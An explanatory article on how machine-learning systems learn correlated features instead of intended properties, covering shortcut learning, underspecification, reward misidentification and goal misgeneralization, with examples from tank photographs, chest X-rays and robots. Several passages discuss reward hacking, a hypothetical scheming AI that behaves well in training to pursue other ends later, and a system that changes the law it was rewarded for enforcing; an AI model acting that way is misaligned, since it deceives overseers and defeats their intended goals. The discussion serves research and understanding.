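# Learned concepts and reward proxies that track observed correlations but miss untested properties

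## What does it mean to track a correlation and miss a property?

Machine learning builds a system from examples instead of hand-written rules. The builders use the examples to represent an intended property, which the system should recognise or pursue. The examples also contain correlated features, which accompany the intended property in training but may not do so elsewhere. A system that has learned a correlated feature instead of the intended property gives right answers as long as the two occur together, and its error shows only when one occurs without the other.

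The best-known example is a story, probably untrue, about a neural network trained to detect tanks. In a version from the late 1990s, researchers working for the Pentagon took 100 photographs of tanks hidden behind trees and 100 of trees alone. They used half of the pictures to train the network, a program whose numerical weights change until its outputs match the labels on its examples, and set the rest aside for testing. The network classified all the test pictures correctly, but it did no better than chance on a new set that the Pentagon commissioned. Someone eventually noticed that all the original tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks.

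In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected versions of the tank story going back to the early 1990s and found no original source for any of them. The versions disagree about the decade, the country, the camera and whose tanks they were. In the 1992 version by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which did much to spread the story, the tanks are in sunshine and the empty woods are under cloud. The most likely origin is a comment that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled making at a talk in Los Angeles about a network that found tanks. In an email written about half a century later and reproduced in the online discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he said he had suggested that the network only told bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern found no sign that anyone confirmed this, and the tank research that best fits the anecdote used image processing that removed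 absolute brightness.

Gwern quotes a real case from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who had students photograph 54 classes of insects preserved in alcohol. The specimens were sorted into boxes by class, and the students worked through one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier trained on these photographs was surprisingly good, but a map of which parts of each image influenced its output showed that it relied on the bubbles instead of the insects.

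### Two rules and four cells

The pictures the network in the story learned from are its training data. The pictures in the vault are a held-out test, which uses unseen examples from the same source as the training data. The Pentagon's later pictures introduced a distribution shift, a change between the situations seen in training and those met afterwards. A photograph can show a tank or no tank in either kind of weather, which gives four combinations, and the original collection contains only two of them.

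| | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|
| **Tank** | 100 photographs. Tank rule: "tank". Weather rule: "tank". | No photographs. Tank rule: "tank". Weather rule: "no tank". |
| **No tank** | No photographs. Tank rule: "no tank". Weather rule: "tank". | 100 photographs. Tank rule: "no tank". Weather rule: "no tank". |

The two rules give the same answer on every photograph in the collection and differ only on the combinations it lacks. A random split puts half the photographs from each filled cell into the held-out test set, so the test set has the same two empty cells as the training data, and both rules score perfectly on it. Ten thousand more photographs from the same two days would leave those cells empty and still not distinguish the rules.

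A few photographs that break the correlation help only a little. The scores of two rules on a test can differ by no more than the share of test items on which the rules disagree. Suppose 2 per cent of the photographs showed a tank in sunshine or an empty wood under cloud. The weather rule would still score 98 per cent on the held-out test, which most engineers would take for success. On a set with equal numbers of each of the four combinations of scene and weather, it would score 50 per cent.

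Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, filled in such a table using a physical robot. They controlled it with vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The instruction told the robot to place a cup on either a left or a right target. In every training demonstration, the left-hand task came with a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and the right-hand task with a green cup and a bare table. One model succeeded in 100 per cent of trials with those pairings. When the researchers crossed the pairings, it succeeded in none, each time attempting the task that matched the scene instead. These results come from a single trained copy, with twenty trials for each combination. A different model, trained on the same demonstrations, still carried out the instruction in 47.5 per cent of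 the crossed trials, so the data alone did not determine which rule a model would learn. Researchers call it underspecification when many different models fit the data and pass the held-out test equally well.

### What counts as a shortcut

In practice, a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a correlated feature and scores well on ordinary tests. Later definitions refer back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts by narrowing the set of possible decision rules in steps. Only some rules fit the training data, and only some of those also pass the held-out test. Shortcuts do both, but they fail on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works.

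The narrowing also separates shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule fits its particular training examples but fails on new ones from the same source, so held-out tests catch it. Gwern points out that some people confuse the two when they tell the tank story. In their versions, the network already fails on pictures held back from the original collection, which would make it a story about overfitting.

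In a toy demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network used position, and its performance fell to random guessing once the researchers controlled for position. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the right rule. The researchers concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Whether a rule counts as a "shortcut" therefore depends on somebody's purpose, which makes shortcuts awkward to measure.

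Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, attempted a measurement by comparing two features on pairs of examples where they conflict. Applied to the tanks, their method needs two sets of pairs. In a weather pair, the photographs differ in weather but agree on whether there is a tank. In a tank pair, they share the weather and differ on the tank. For each set one computes

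S = average over pairs of (same output − same true label),

where "same output" is 1 if the model gives both photographs the same answer and 0 otherwise, and "same true label" works likewise. Weather is a shortcut relative to the tank if S for the weather pairs is lower than S for the tank pairs. Half the difference is the shortcut bias, which runs from 0 to 1.

A network that uses only the sky gives different answers on a weather pair, where the true labels match, so S = 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same answer on a tank pair, where the labels differ, so S = 1 − 0 = 1. Its bias is (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the maximum. A network that uses only tanks gets S = 0 on both sets and a bias of 0. The original collection contains no pairs of either kind, because any two of its photographs differ in both respects or in neither. The bias therefore can't be calculated without a picture from an empty cell. One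 picture is enough, because a tank in sunshine forms a weather pair with any cloudy tank and a tank pair with any sunny wood.

A weakness of the formula is that it is informative mainly about features that somebody has named beforehand. Li and colleagues prove that any classifier with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to the feature that determines the label. The result depends a good deal on a loose definition of "feature", which covers any function of the input that takes as many values as there are classes. The classifier's own output is such a function, and whenever the classifier errs, its output counts as a shortcut with the maximum bias.

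*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a different definition, which does not use pairs. Under this definition, a feature is spurious if it provides information about the right answer that the core feature lacks during training, but provides no such information in deployment. The tank photographs do not meet this condition, because when a tank is plainly visible, its presence determines the label and the weather adds no information. The definition suits messier data, such as photographs in which branches hide most of the tank and the weather helps predict the label.

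### A wrong concept, a wrong reward or a wrong goal

In the tank story, the error is in a concept the network learned. A network turns each input into patterns of numbers, called its internal representation, and computes its answer from them. The designers want part of this representation to stand for "tank", but the part that determines the answer stands for "overcast", so anything that relies on that part also confuses overcast skies with tanks.

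Systems that act can also go wrong in their reward. An agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, and in reinforcement learning a training procedure adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward, a numerical score. The true reward would measure exactly what the designers want. They usually do not have it in training and use a proxy reward, which they either write by hand or learn from data. For something like a helpful answer nobody can write the formula, so developers train a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to score behaviour and whose scores then train another system. Commonly people compare two pieces of behaviour, A and B, and the developers fit scores r under the assumption that

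probability of preferring B = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as B's score rises further above A's. Like the tank network, the reward model learns from labelled examples, and correlated features can mislead it in the same way.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this with a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In most of the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Along that path, the distance between spoon and mouth and the signed difference in their positions, which can go below zero, fall together. The reward model learned the signed difference. It predicted 97.6 per cent of held-out preferences correctly, about the same as in training, so it had not overfitted. The policy trained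 on its scores moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it, where the signed difference is lower still. It succeeded in 60 per cent of runs, against 99 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward. The researchers computed the preferences from a known true reward, so careless raters cannot explain the failure.

They call this reward misidentification, which means learning a reward that predicts held-out judgements well but produces bad behaviour when optimised. Reward hacking is the wider term, and covers any policy that scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, the difficulty arises because developers first estimate the objective from data and then optimise it, and the optimisation shifts the distribution.

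An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training reward is correct. If it competently pursues that goal after a distribution shift, the failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and kept incurring penalties, even though its observations included them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar failure in the video game CoinRun.

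Terms vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" for cases where the given goal is an imperfect proxy, while Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "specification gaming" and distinguishes an incorrect specification from an underspecified one. The distinction matters for repair because a perfect reward would fix reward misidentification but not goal misgeneralization, and a single system can have both.

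### Plain incompetence

An agent can also fail because it lacks the ability to do the task. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent in that state scores about zero, but the one that followed the wrong bot scored far below zero because it still navigated well, to the wrong places. Langosco and colleagues consider this second kind of failure more dangerous because a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas incompetence causes accidents.

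An AI system can also make a mistake because it lacks information, even if it hasn't learned the wrong thing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a system that tells a user a joke about death that would ordinarily be funny, without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

To separate a wrong goal from a missing ability, Shah and colleagues provisionally propose counting a model as capable of a task if a little tuning quickly gets it to do the task well. This distinction is harder to make for classifiers, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. A network that sorts photographs by the sky might be unable to find a tank, or might find one easily after tuning on a few sunny examples. In either case, it would score at chance on the Pentagon's new pictures.

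## Why do the training data not settle what a model learns?

The tank photographs cover only two of the four combinations of scene and weather, and a rule can answer either way on each of the other two. Four rules therefore fit the photographs: answer "tank" when there is a tank, when the sky is cloudy, when both hold, or when either does. The number of rules that fit grows very fast with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, and if a perfectly labelled data set covers 100 of them, 2⁹²⁴ rules still fit it.

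The training data therefore do not fully determine which rule a model learns. The result also depends on the learning method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to produce some of the rules that fit the data rather than others. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much the rules that training produces differ from one another, and on whether the method tends to produce the intended one.

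### Same score, different rule

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) starts with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the usual formula for the share of people infected at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), gives 30 per cent for the first pair and less than 5 per cent for the second. A fitting program may return either pair, depending on its starting guess, so the forecast can be badly wrong even though the form of the model is exactly right in this example.

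The researchers then looked for the same problem in deep networks by training a system many times, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the network's initial weights. After checking that the copies did equally well on the held-out test, they ran them on stress tests, each of which probes a property the held-out test leaves out. Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 averaged 75.9 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the normal pictures was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on scans from a type of camera missing from training than on the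 held-out test.

All fifty copies of the ImageNet model did much worse on pixelated pictures, and the 56-point drop in accuracy is far larger than the spread between copies. Most of the drop therefore comes from something the copies share, and the seed explains only the rest.

The seed mattered more in the language experiments. The researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and adapted each one twenty times to score how similar two sentences are. The 100 models agreed about equally well with human scores (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). For the stress test, they measured how much closer a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. They then correlated these differences with the share of women in each profession in US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.3 in some copies and 0.7 in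 others, and it was only weakly related to accuracy. A model could evidently do the task well without relying much on gender stereotypes, but the ordinary test did not favour the copies that relied on them less.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the shortcut improves the score. Doctors often draw in ink around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, and their suspicion may rest on information that the photograph lacks. In that case, the most accurate classifier has to use the ink. With underspecification, a good rule scores as well as a bad one, so a developer could in principle get the good rule without losing accuracy.

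Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, later found a sharper split among small transformer language models trained to turn statements into questions. English forms these questions by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front. In all the training questions, the main auxiliary was also the first one in the original statement, so the rule "move the first auxiliary" fitted equally well. The sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" distinguishes the two rules, because the correct question begins with "Does" and the simpler rule produces "Doesn't". Models from all 50 random seeds scored 100 per cent on the held-out test. On sentences that distinguish the rules, the runs that stabilised ended at either 100 per cent or 0, and some mixtures of training data produced both outcomes.

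The mix of training data also affected how often models learned the English rule. Some training sets included a side task of copying statements. When none of these statements had a clause between subject and verb, like the one in the unicorn sentence, the models trained from all 50 seeds failed to learn the rule. When all the statements had such a clause, most of the models learned it. Copying a sentence is consistent with both rules about questions, so data can influence the choice between two rules without ruling either out.

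*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split among 270 transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or by counting. All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out strings. On strings with equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order, one group followed the nesting rule, another counted, and a small third group judged by the first bracket alone. The networks differed in size and training settings as well as random seed, so chance explains only part of the split.

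*PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty language model training runs, found that accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was generally consistent across random seeds, except in two runs where the training error had spiked. This is expected if the training data underspecify what a model learns, because models can learn different rules that do equally well on a benchmark.

### How training chooses

Neural networks have a simplicity bias, meaning they tend to learn simple functions even when more complicated ones would also fit the data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme demonstration that Harshay Shah and colleagues published in 2020. They trained networks on images that joined two small pictures, always a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either picture was enough to tell the classes apart, but every network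 used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change its predictions. The same was true of larger networks and of groups of networks whose predictions the researchers combined.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the vague idea of a "simple" feature with two quantities that can be varied separately. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the paper's artificial data, the intended feature indicated the right class 90 per cent of the time. A second feature did so only 85 per cent of the time, but its signal was 64 times stronger. Networks relied on the second feature more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. An image classifier similarly preferred the larger of two coloured shapes even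 when the smaller one predicted the label better. Availability can therefore lead a network to rely on a less predictive feature, as well as decide between equally predictive ones.

One reason is that learning one feature can keep a network from learning another that would reduce the same error. Training changes a network's weights in proportion to how wrong its current answers are. If one feature removes most of the error early, later changes are small, and the network may not learn the other feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight.

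A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a model receives two numbers for each tank photograph. The sky fills most of the frame and reads +3 if cloudy and −3 if sunny. The tank is small and reads +1 if present and −1 if absent. The model computes

score = (sky weight × sky) + (tank weight × tank)

and gives "tank" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Both weights start at zero. Each photograph moves a weight by an amount proportional to the feature's reading times the error, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. The sky weight therefore grows three times as fast as the tank weight. Since the sky's reading is also three times as large, the sky contributes nine times as much to the score.

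When the score for a tank under a cloudy sky reaches 5, the model gives the right answer a probability of 99.3 per cent. The sky contributes 4.5 points and the tank 0.5. The error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067, so training now changes the weights about 75 times more slowly than at the start. For a tank in sunshine, the score is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the model puts the probability of a tank at 1.8 per cent. If the model had been trained on the tank readings alone, it would have reached the same confidence with a tank weight ten times as large.

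Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) prove in *Gradient Starvation* that, for a simplified class of networks, when learning couples two features of unequal strength, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's response to the weaker. They also trained a network to separate two crescents of points. When the crescents were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network ignored one of the two directions in which they differed. Longer training and several common remedies did not change this.

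The same arithmetic gives some reason to hope that rare counterexamples can help. If one photograph in the next hundred shows a tank in sunshine, the model's error on it is 0.98, while its errors on the other 99 add up to only 0.66. That photograph therefore affects training more than all the others combined, lowering the sky weight and raising the tank weight. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that this happens in real networks. Once the shortcut fits the easy examples, the few that contradict it gain influence, which in capable models can be enough to overcome simplicity bias. A few unusual examples may therefore help much more in training than in a test, where they barely change the average.

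The toy model is a weighted sum, and it relies on the sky because neither feature is ever wrong in training. When Hermann and colleagues used two features that were each sometimes wrong, weighted sums were relatively unbiased. The bias appeared when they added a layer of nonlinear units, which practical networks have.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the rule that minimises

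bits needed to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example,

where N is the number of examples and the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts the labels than the best possible predictor does. Take a classifier that must tell water birds from land birds, with these invented costs:

| Rule relies on | Bits to describe | Extra bits per example | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
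| Water in the background | 100 | 0.30 | below 3,600 |
| The bird's body | 1,000 | 0.05 | 3,600 to 100,000 |
| The body and the quirks of each photo site | 5,000 | 0.01 | above 100,000 |

With more data, a network first stops using the crude shortcut. With still more, it can adopt a complicated one that predicts slightly better at the training sites but may fail elsewhere. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and report that networks switched features in the predicted order. On the original tank photographs, the weather rule makes no errors, so it has no extra penalty per example, and no value of N gives the tank rule a lower total penalty.

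Even routine training settings affect what a model learns. In the game-theoretic study that supplied the measure of shortcut bias, Li and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour correlated with the label. Networks learned colour quickly and digit shape only later. Random noise in the images strengthened the shortcut, although the noise carried no information about the label, and training on smaller batches weakened it. Which rule counts as simple also seems to depend on the network. In the bracket experiment, a penalty on large weights pushed two-layer networks towards the nesting rule and pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting.

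### Smiles and happiness

The worry about AI goals is older than most of these experiments. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed teaching machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would not be fooled.

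In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that telling two things apart is different from deciding whether they belong in the same category. Any program can tell a smile from a molecular smiley face, since the pixels differ. But if the training pictures show only smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a concept that includes molecular smiley faces fits the labels as well as one that excludes them. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, which can be divided into two classes in 2^(2^65,536) ways. A machine's inductive bias determines which division it learns, while the correct division depends on what people want.

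He also argues, without relying on counting, that the boundaries of a concept such as "good" depend on values that people may work out only when a new case forces them to. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody then was on life support. This seems to me the harder part of the problem, because a better inductive bias cannot recover a judgement that the people who labelled the data had not yet made.

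Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* (2021) describes the same difficulty without assuming that there is one true concept to find. He treats "happiness" as a label for a bundle of features that usually occur together: a feeling of well-being, smiles, certain brain chemicals, and saying "I am happy" in surveys. But people with frozen facial muscles can be happy without smiling, and a program can print "I am happy" endlessly. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the features stop occurring together and the label no longer clearly applies. A reward that depends on the label then splinters too.

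His main example is an AI system that earns reward when people click "I'm happy with that interaction". In the training data, the people who click are almost exactly the people who smile, so the system could learn to pursue either clicks or smiles. The choice is harmless as long as raising one also raises the other. But a smiling person may leave before reaching the survey, or a bored one may click at random. The system's own actions can also break the correlation. For example, a system rewarded for enforcing the law may have been trained while the law was fixed, and later become powerful enough to change it.

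Splitting a label causes little trouble when it is only used for description, because one can coin a second word, but when the label defines a system's goal, the split determines which people the goal covers. If designers conclude that people with severe amnesia lack "true happiness", a system that maximises true happiness can sacrifice whatever happiness they do have. Armstrong's proposals for extending a concept past such a split, later known as concept extrapolation, are covered with the training methods.

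### Does counting the rules prove anything?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, criticize an argument similar to Yudkowsky's count. Joe Carlsmith had argued that a scheming AI, one that behaves well in training in order to pursue other ends later, could have almost any goal, whereas an AI that values good behavior for its own sake needs a fairly specific one. Since there are "more" possible schemers, training should tend to produce them, other things being equal.

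Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong answers elsewhere, but the network generalised. Training can also find bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the test. These networks lay close to the one that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 per cent on the test.

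Defenders of counting arguments replied in the essay's comments that one should count programs or settings of the weights instead of functions. A simple function fixes only a few bits and leaves the rest free, so many settings produce it. By this count, networks should generalise, which agrees with the bias towards simplicity named in the title of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). Another commenter asked what counting adds once functions are already weighted by simplicity.

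The result of a counting argument depends on what one counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random. A commenter objected that goals friendly to humans take up a tiny share on almost any way of counting. The post's author replied that DNA sequences that produce legs are equally rare among the possible sequences for animals as intelligent as a mouse, and that a selection process can still produce legs reliably.

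Belrose and Pope are right that having a huge number of rules that fit the training data does not make a bad one probable. But their addition example shows only that a network can avoid overfitting, which the tank network also did. A preference for simple functions also led Shah's networks to rely on the digits instead of the vehicles.

The essay also cites evidence that models which score well in training do well on rather different test sets. D'Amour and colleagues' results across different systems fit this. A larger image classifier beat ResNet-50 by 86.2 per cent to 75.9 on normal pictures and by 55.5 to 19.7 on pixelated ones. But among copies of a single system, the score on normal pictures did little to predict the score on pixelated ones.

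One commenter cited CoinRun as a reason for optimism. An agent had learned to run to the right because the coin was always there, and placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to correct this. A vast number of odd rules also fit the altered levels, but training did not produce any of them. In practice, training seems to produce one of a few simple rules, so data that rule out the most available shortcut can be enough to get the intended rule, provided somebody knows what that shortcut is.

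### Shared concepts, and what guides behaviour

If different learners tend to form the same concepts, the intended one may be easy to find. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world favours certain summaries of it, so a wide range of minds will form roughly the same concepts. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow more capable, even between image models and text models.

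*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) offers partial support for the claim that training data do not settle what a model learns. It compared the predictions of language models that differed only in their random seed. The models first grew more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and small ones never did. Convergence was weaker for rare words, and weaker for content words such as nouns than for function words such as "the". The study measured predictions, not concepts, but the pattern gives slight reason to doubt that models will converge first on words like "happiness".

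Even if networks converge on the same concept, it may not be the intended one. All of Shah's networks converged on the digit. A natural concept may also be a shortcut. The weather, for example, is at least as real a feature of the world as the presence of a tank.

The success of language models is stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's pessimism about learning concepts from examples. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that assistants follow kinds of instructions they never saw in training, including in other languages even when the instruction examples were in English. A current model can also explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person. Hibbard's prediction that capable machines would draw such distinctions looks much more plausible than it did in 2008.

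The counterargument is that a model can represent a concept without being guided by it. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this, arguing that even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would produce smiles by whatever means it had, because its designers had made smiles the target. Similarly, a model that understands happiness can still be rewarded for clicks.

Belrose and Pope doubt that a system has a precise inner goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is targeting flies or small black dots. They think the question has no exact answer, and that what matters is that the system behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. That is reasonable as long as flies and small black dots appear together. When they don't, a frog that responds to dots will behave differently from one that responds to flies, however we describe their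 goals.

The bracket experiment shows that a network can learn a rule without applying it to new input. The models that judged new strings by the first bracket alone had scored at least 99 per cent on familiar strings. That rule gets half of the badly formed familiar strings wrong, so the models must have had a better one. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket rule was left over from early training and that the network had learned to suppress it only on familiar input. They also found components that tracked whether brackets were properly nested. Models with such components usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, so the components helped predict behaviour. But disabling the components one type at a time showed that some had made the models less likely to follow the nesting rule.

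## What have classifiers learned in place of the intended property?

In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published a comparison in *Communications Materials* of two neural networks that estimated the make-up of a titanium alloy from X-ray measurements. Both were highly accurate in ordinary tests, but one had learned to use the physical signal, while the other relied on the noise around it.

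The alloy, Ti–6Al–4V, contains about 6 per cent aluminium and 4 per cent vanadium. Its atoms form two crystal structures, called the alpha and beta phases, and the networks had to estimate the proportion of each. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at angles where the waves from successive layers of atoms reinforce one another. Bragg's law gives these angles:

2d sin θ = nλ,

where d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, λ is the wavelength and n is a whole number. The two phases have different spacings, so each produces bright peaks at its own angles, and the relative strength of the two sets of peaks depends on how much of each phase is present.

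*AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes two networks, IE and ISE. Researchers trained both on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, trained ISE further on simulated diffraction patterns, and then fine-tuned both on only 250 experimental patterns. Robustness tests and maps of which parts of a pattern influenced the output showed that IE relied on background texture and pixel noise, while ISE relied on the peaks. Radar Digital gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear from its account how much accuracy IE would lose on patterns with a different background.

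An earlier study of the same alloy, *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V*, suggests one way that noise could reveal a metal's composition. Its 3,008 patterns came from video sequences of the metal during heat treatment. The share of beta changes over such a run, and the background may also drift with time or temperature. If the patterns in Mehdi's 2026 study came from similar runs, and the training and test patterns came from the same runs, the background would help predict the composition in both sets. This is a guess, but bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs revealed the correct label in much the same way.

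The simulated patterns probably helped because their noise was unrelated to the proportions of the two phases. In a simulation, the programmer chooses the proportions and the physics determines the peaks, so any noise is unrelated to the proportions unless somebody makes it so. A network trained on such patterns has to use the peaks, and it has already learned to do so before it is trained on the 250 real patterns. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the extra stage made the peaks more available. A simpler explanation is that ISE benefited from training on more diffraction patterns of any kind. One could test this by pretraining a third network on simulated patterns in which the noise did follow the proportions. If that network relied on noise after fine-tuning, then what mattered in the original simulations was that the noise and the proportions were unrelated.

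### Hospitals and scanners

John Zech and colleagues had measured a similar failure in 2018, after training networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH images, so an X-ray's source was a good clue to the diagnosis.

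Such studies usually measure performance by the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the combined data from the two institutions, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network could easily apply this rule, since one trained to recognise the source of an image was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

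The pneumonia network trained on both institutions scored 0.931 on held-out images from them, but only 0.815 on images from a third source, Indiana University. This drop could have come from differences in patients or equipment, so to test whether the network used the hospital as a clue, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on its own held-out images. When it was ten times as common at one, the network's score rose on the held-out images but not on the Indiana images.

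Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many public data sets combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source with X-rays of other people from another. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found that networks trained on such data did very well on held-out tests but much worse on images from other hospitals. The networks relied partly on the letters that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

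In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether using the same equipment everywhere avoids the problem. They used photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique in which a laser pulse makes tissue give off ultrasound. The strength of the signal at different wavelengths of light carries information about blood and oxygen. The researchers had calf images from 295 people, taken on two machines of the same model. Of these people, 153 had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs.

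The two machines nevertheless left different artefacts in their images. One had four broken sensors and produced faint rings of noise. In the other, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. Even after the researchers corrected for these faults, filtered the noise and aligned the images by depth, a network could identify the machine with an AUROC of 1.0. With all the wavelengths, it reached 0.98 from patches three millimetres square, about 1 per cent of the image. Diagnosing the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

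They then selected training patients so that illness and machine were correlated to a chosen degree, measured by the coefficient φ, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when either determines the other. If half the patients are ill and half are on each machine, guessing the diagnosis from the machine alone is right in a share (1 + |φ|)/2 of cases. When |φ| is 0.5, the guess is right in 75 per cent of cases and its AUROC is 0.75. The machine then predicts the diagnosis almost as well as the networks can from the leg itself, and it is far easier to recognise.

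Networks trained at that strength did well on test patients with the same correlation or a stronger one, but their AUROC fell steadily as the correlation in the test set weakened and then reversed. They tended to classify patients on the first machine as ill and patients on the second as healthy. Between the two machines, the share of healthy people they correctly identified differed by 50 percentage points and the share of ill people by 31 points, although with so few patients the uncertainty range for the second figure extends down to zero. Networks trained on data without the correlation performed consistently on every test set, and their differences between machines were small enough to be due to chance.

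The bias was already visible at a strength of 0.25, where predicting from the machine alone is right only 62.5 per cent of the time. A correlation of that size could arise without an unusual study design, either because one hospital treats sicker patients than another or by chance in a small sample. Bender and colleagues point out that even using a single machine may not prevent the problem, because its sensors age. If researchers scan the healthy volunteers first and the patients later, the network may learn to detect the age of the sensors.

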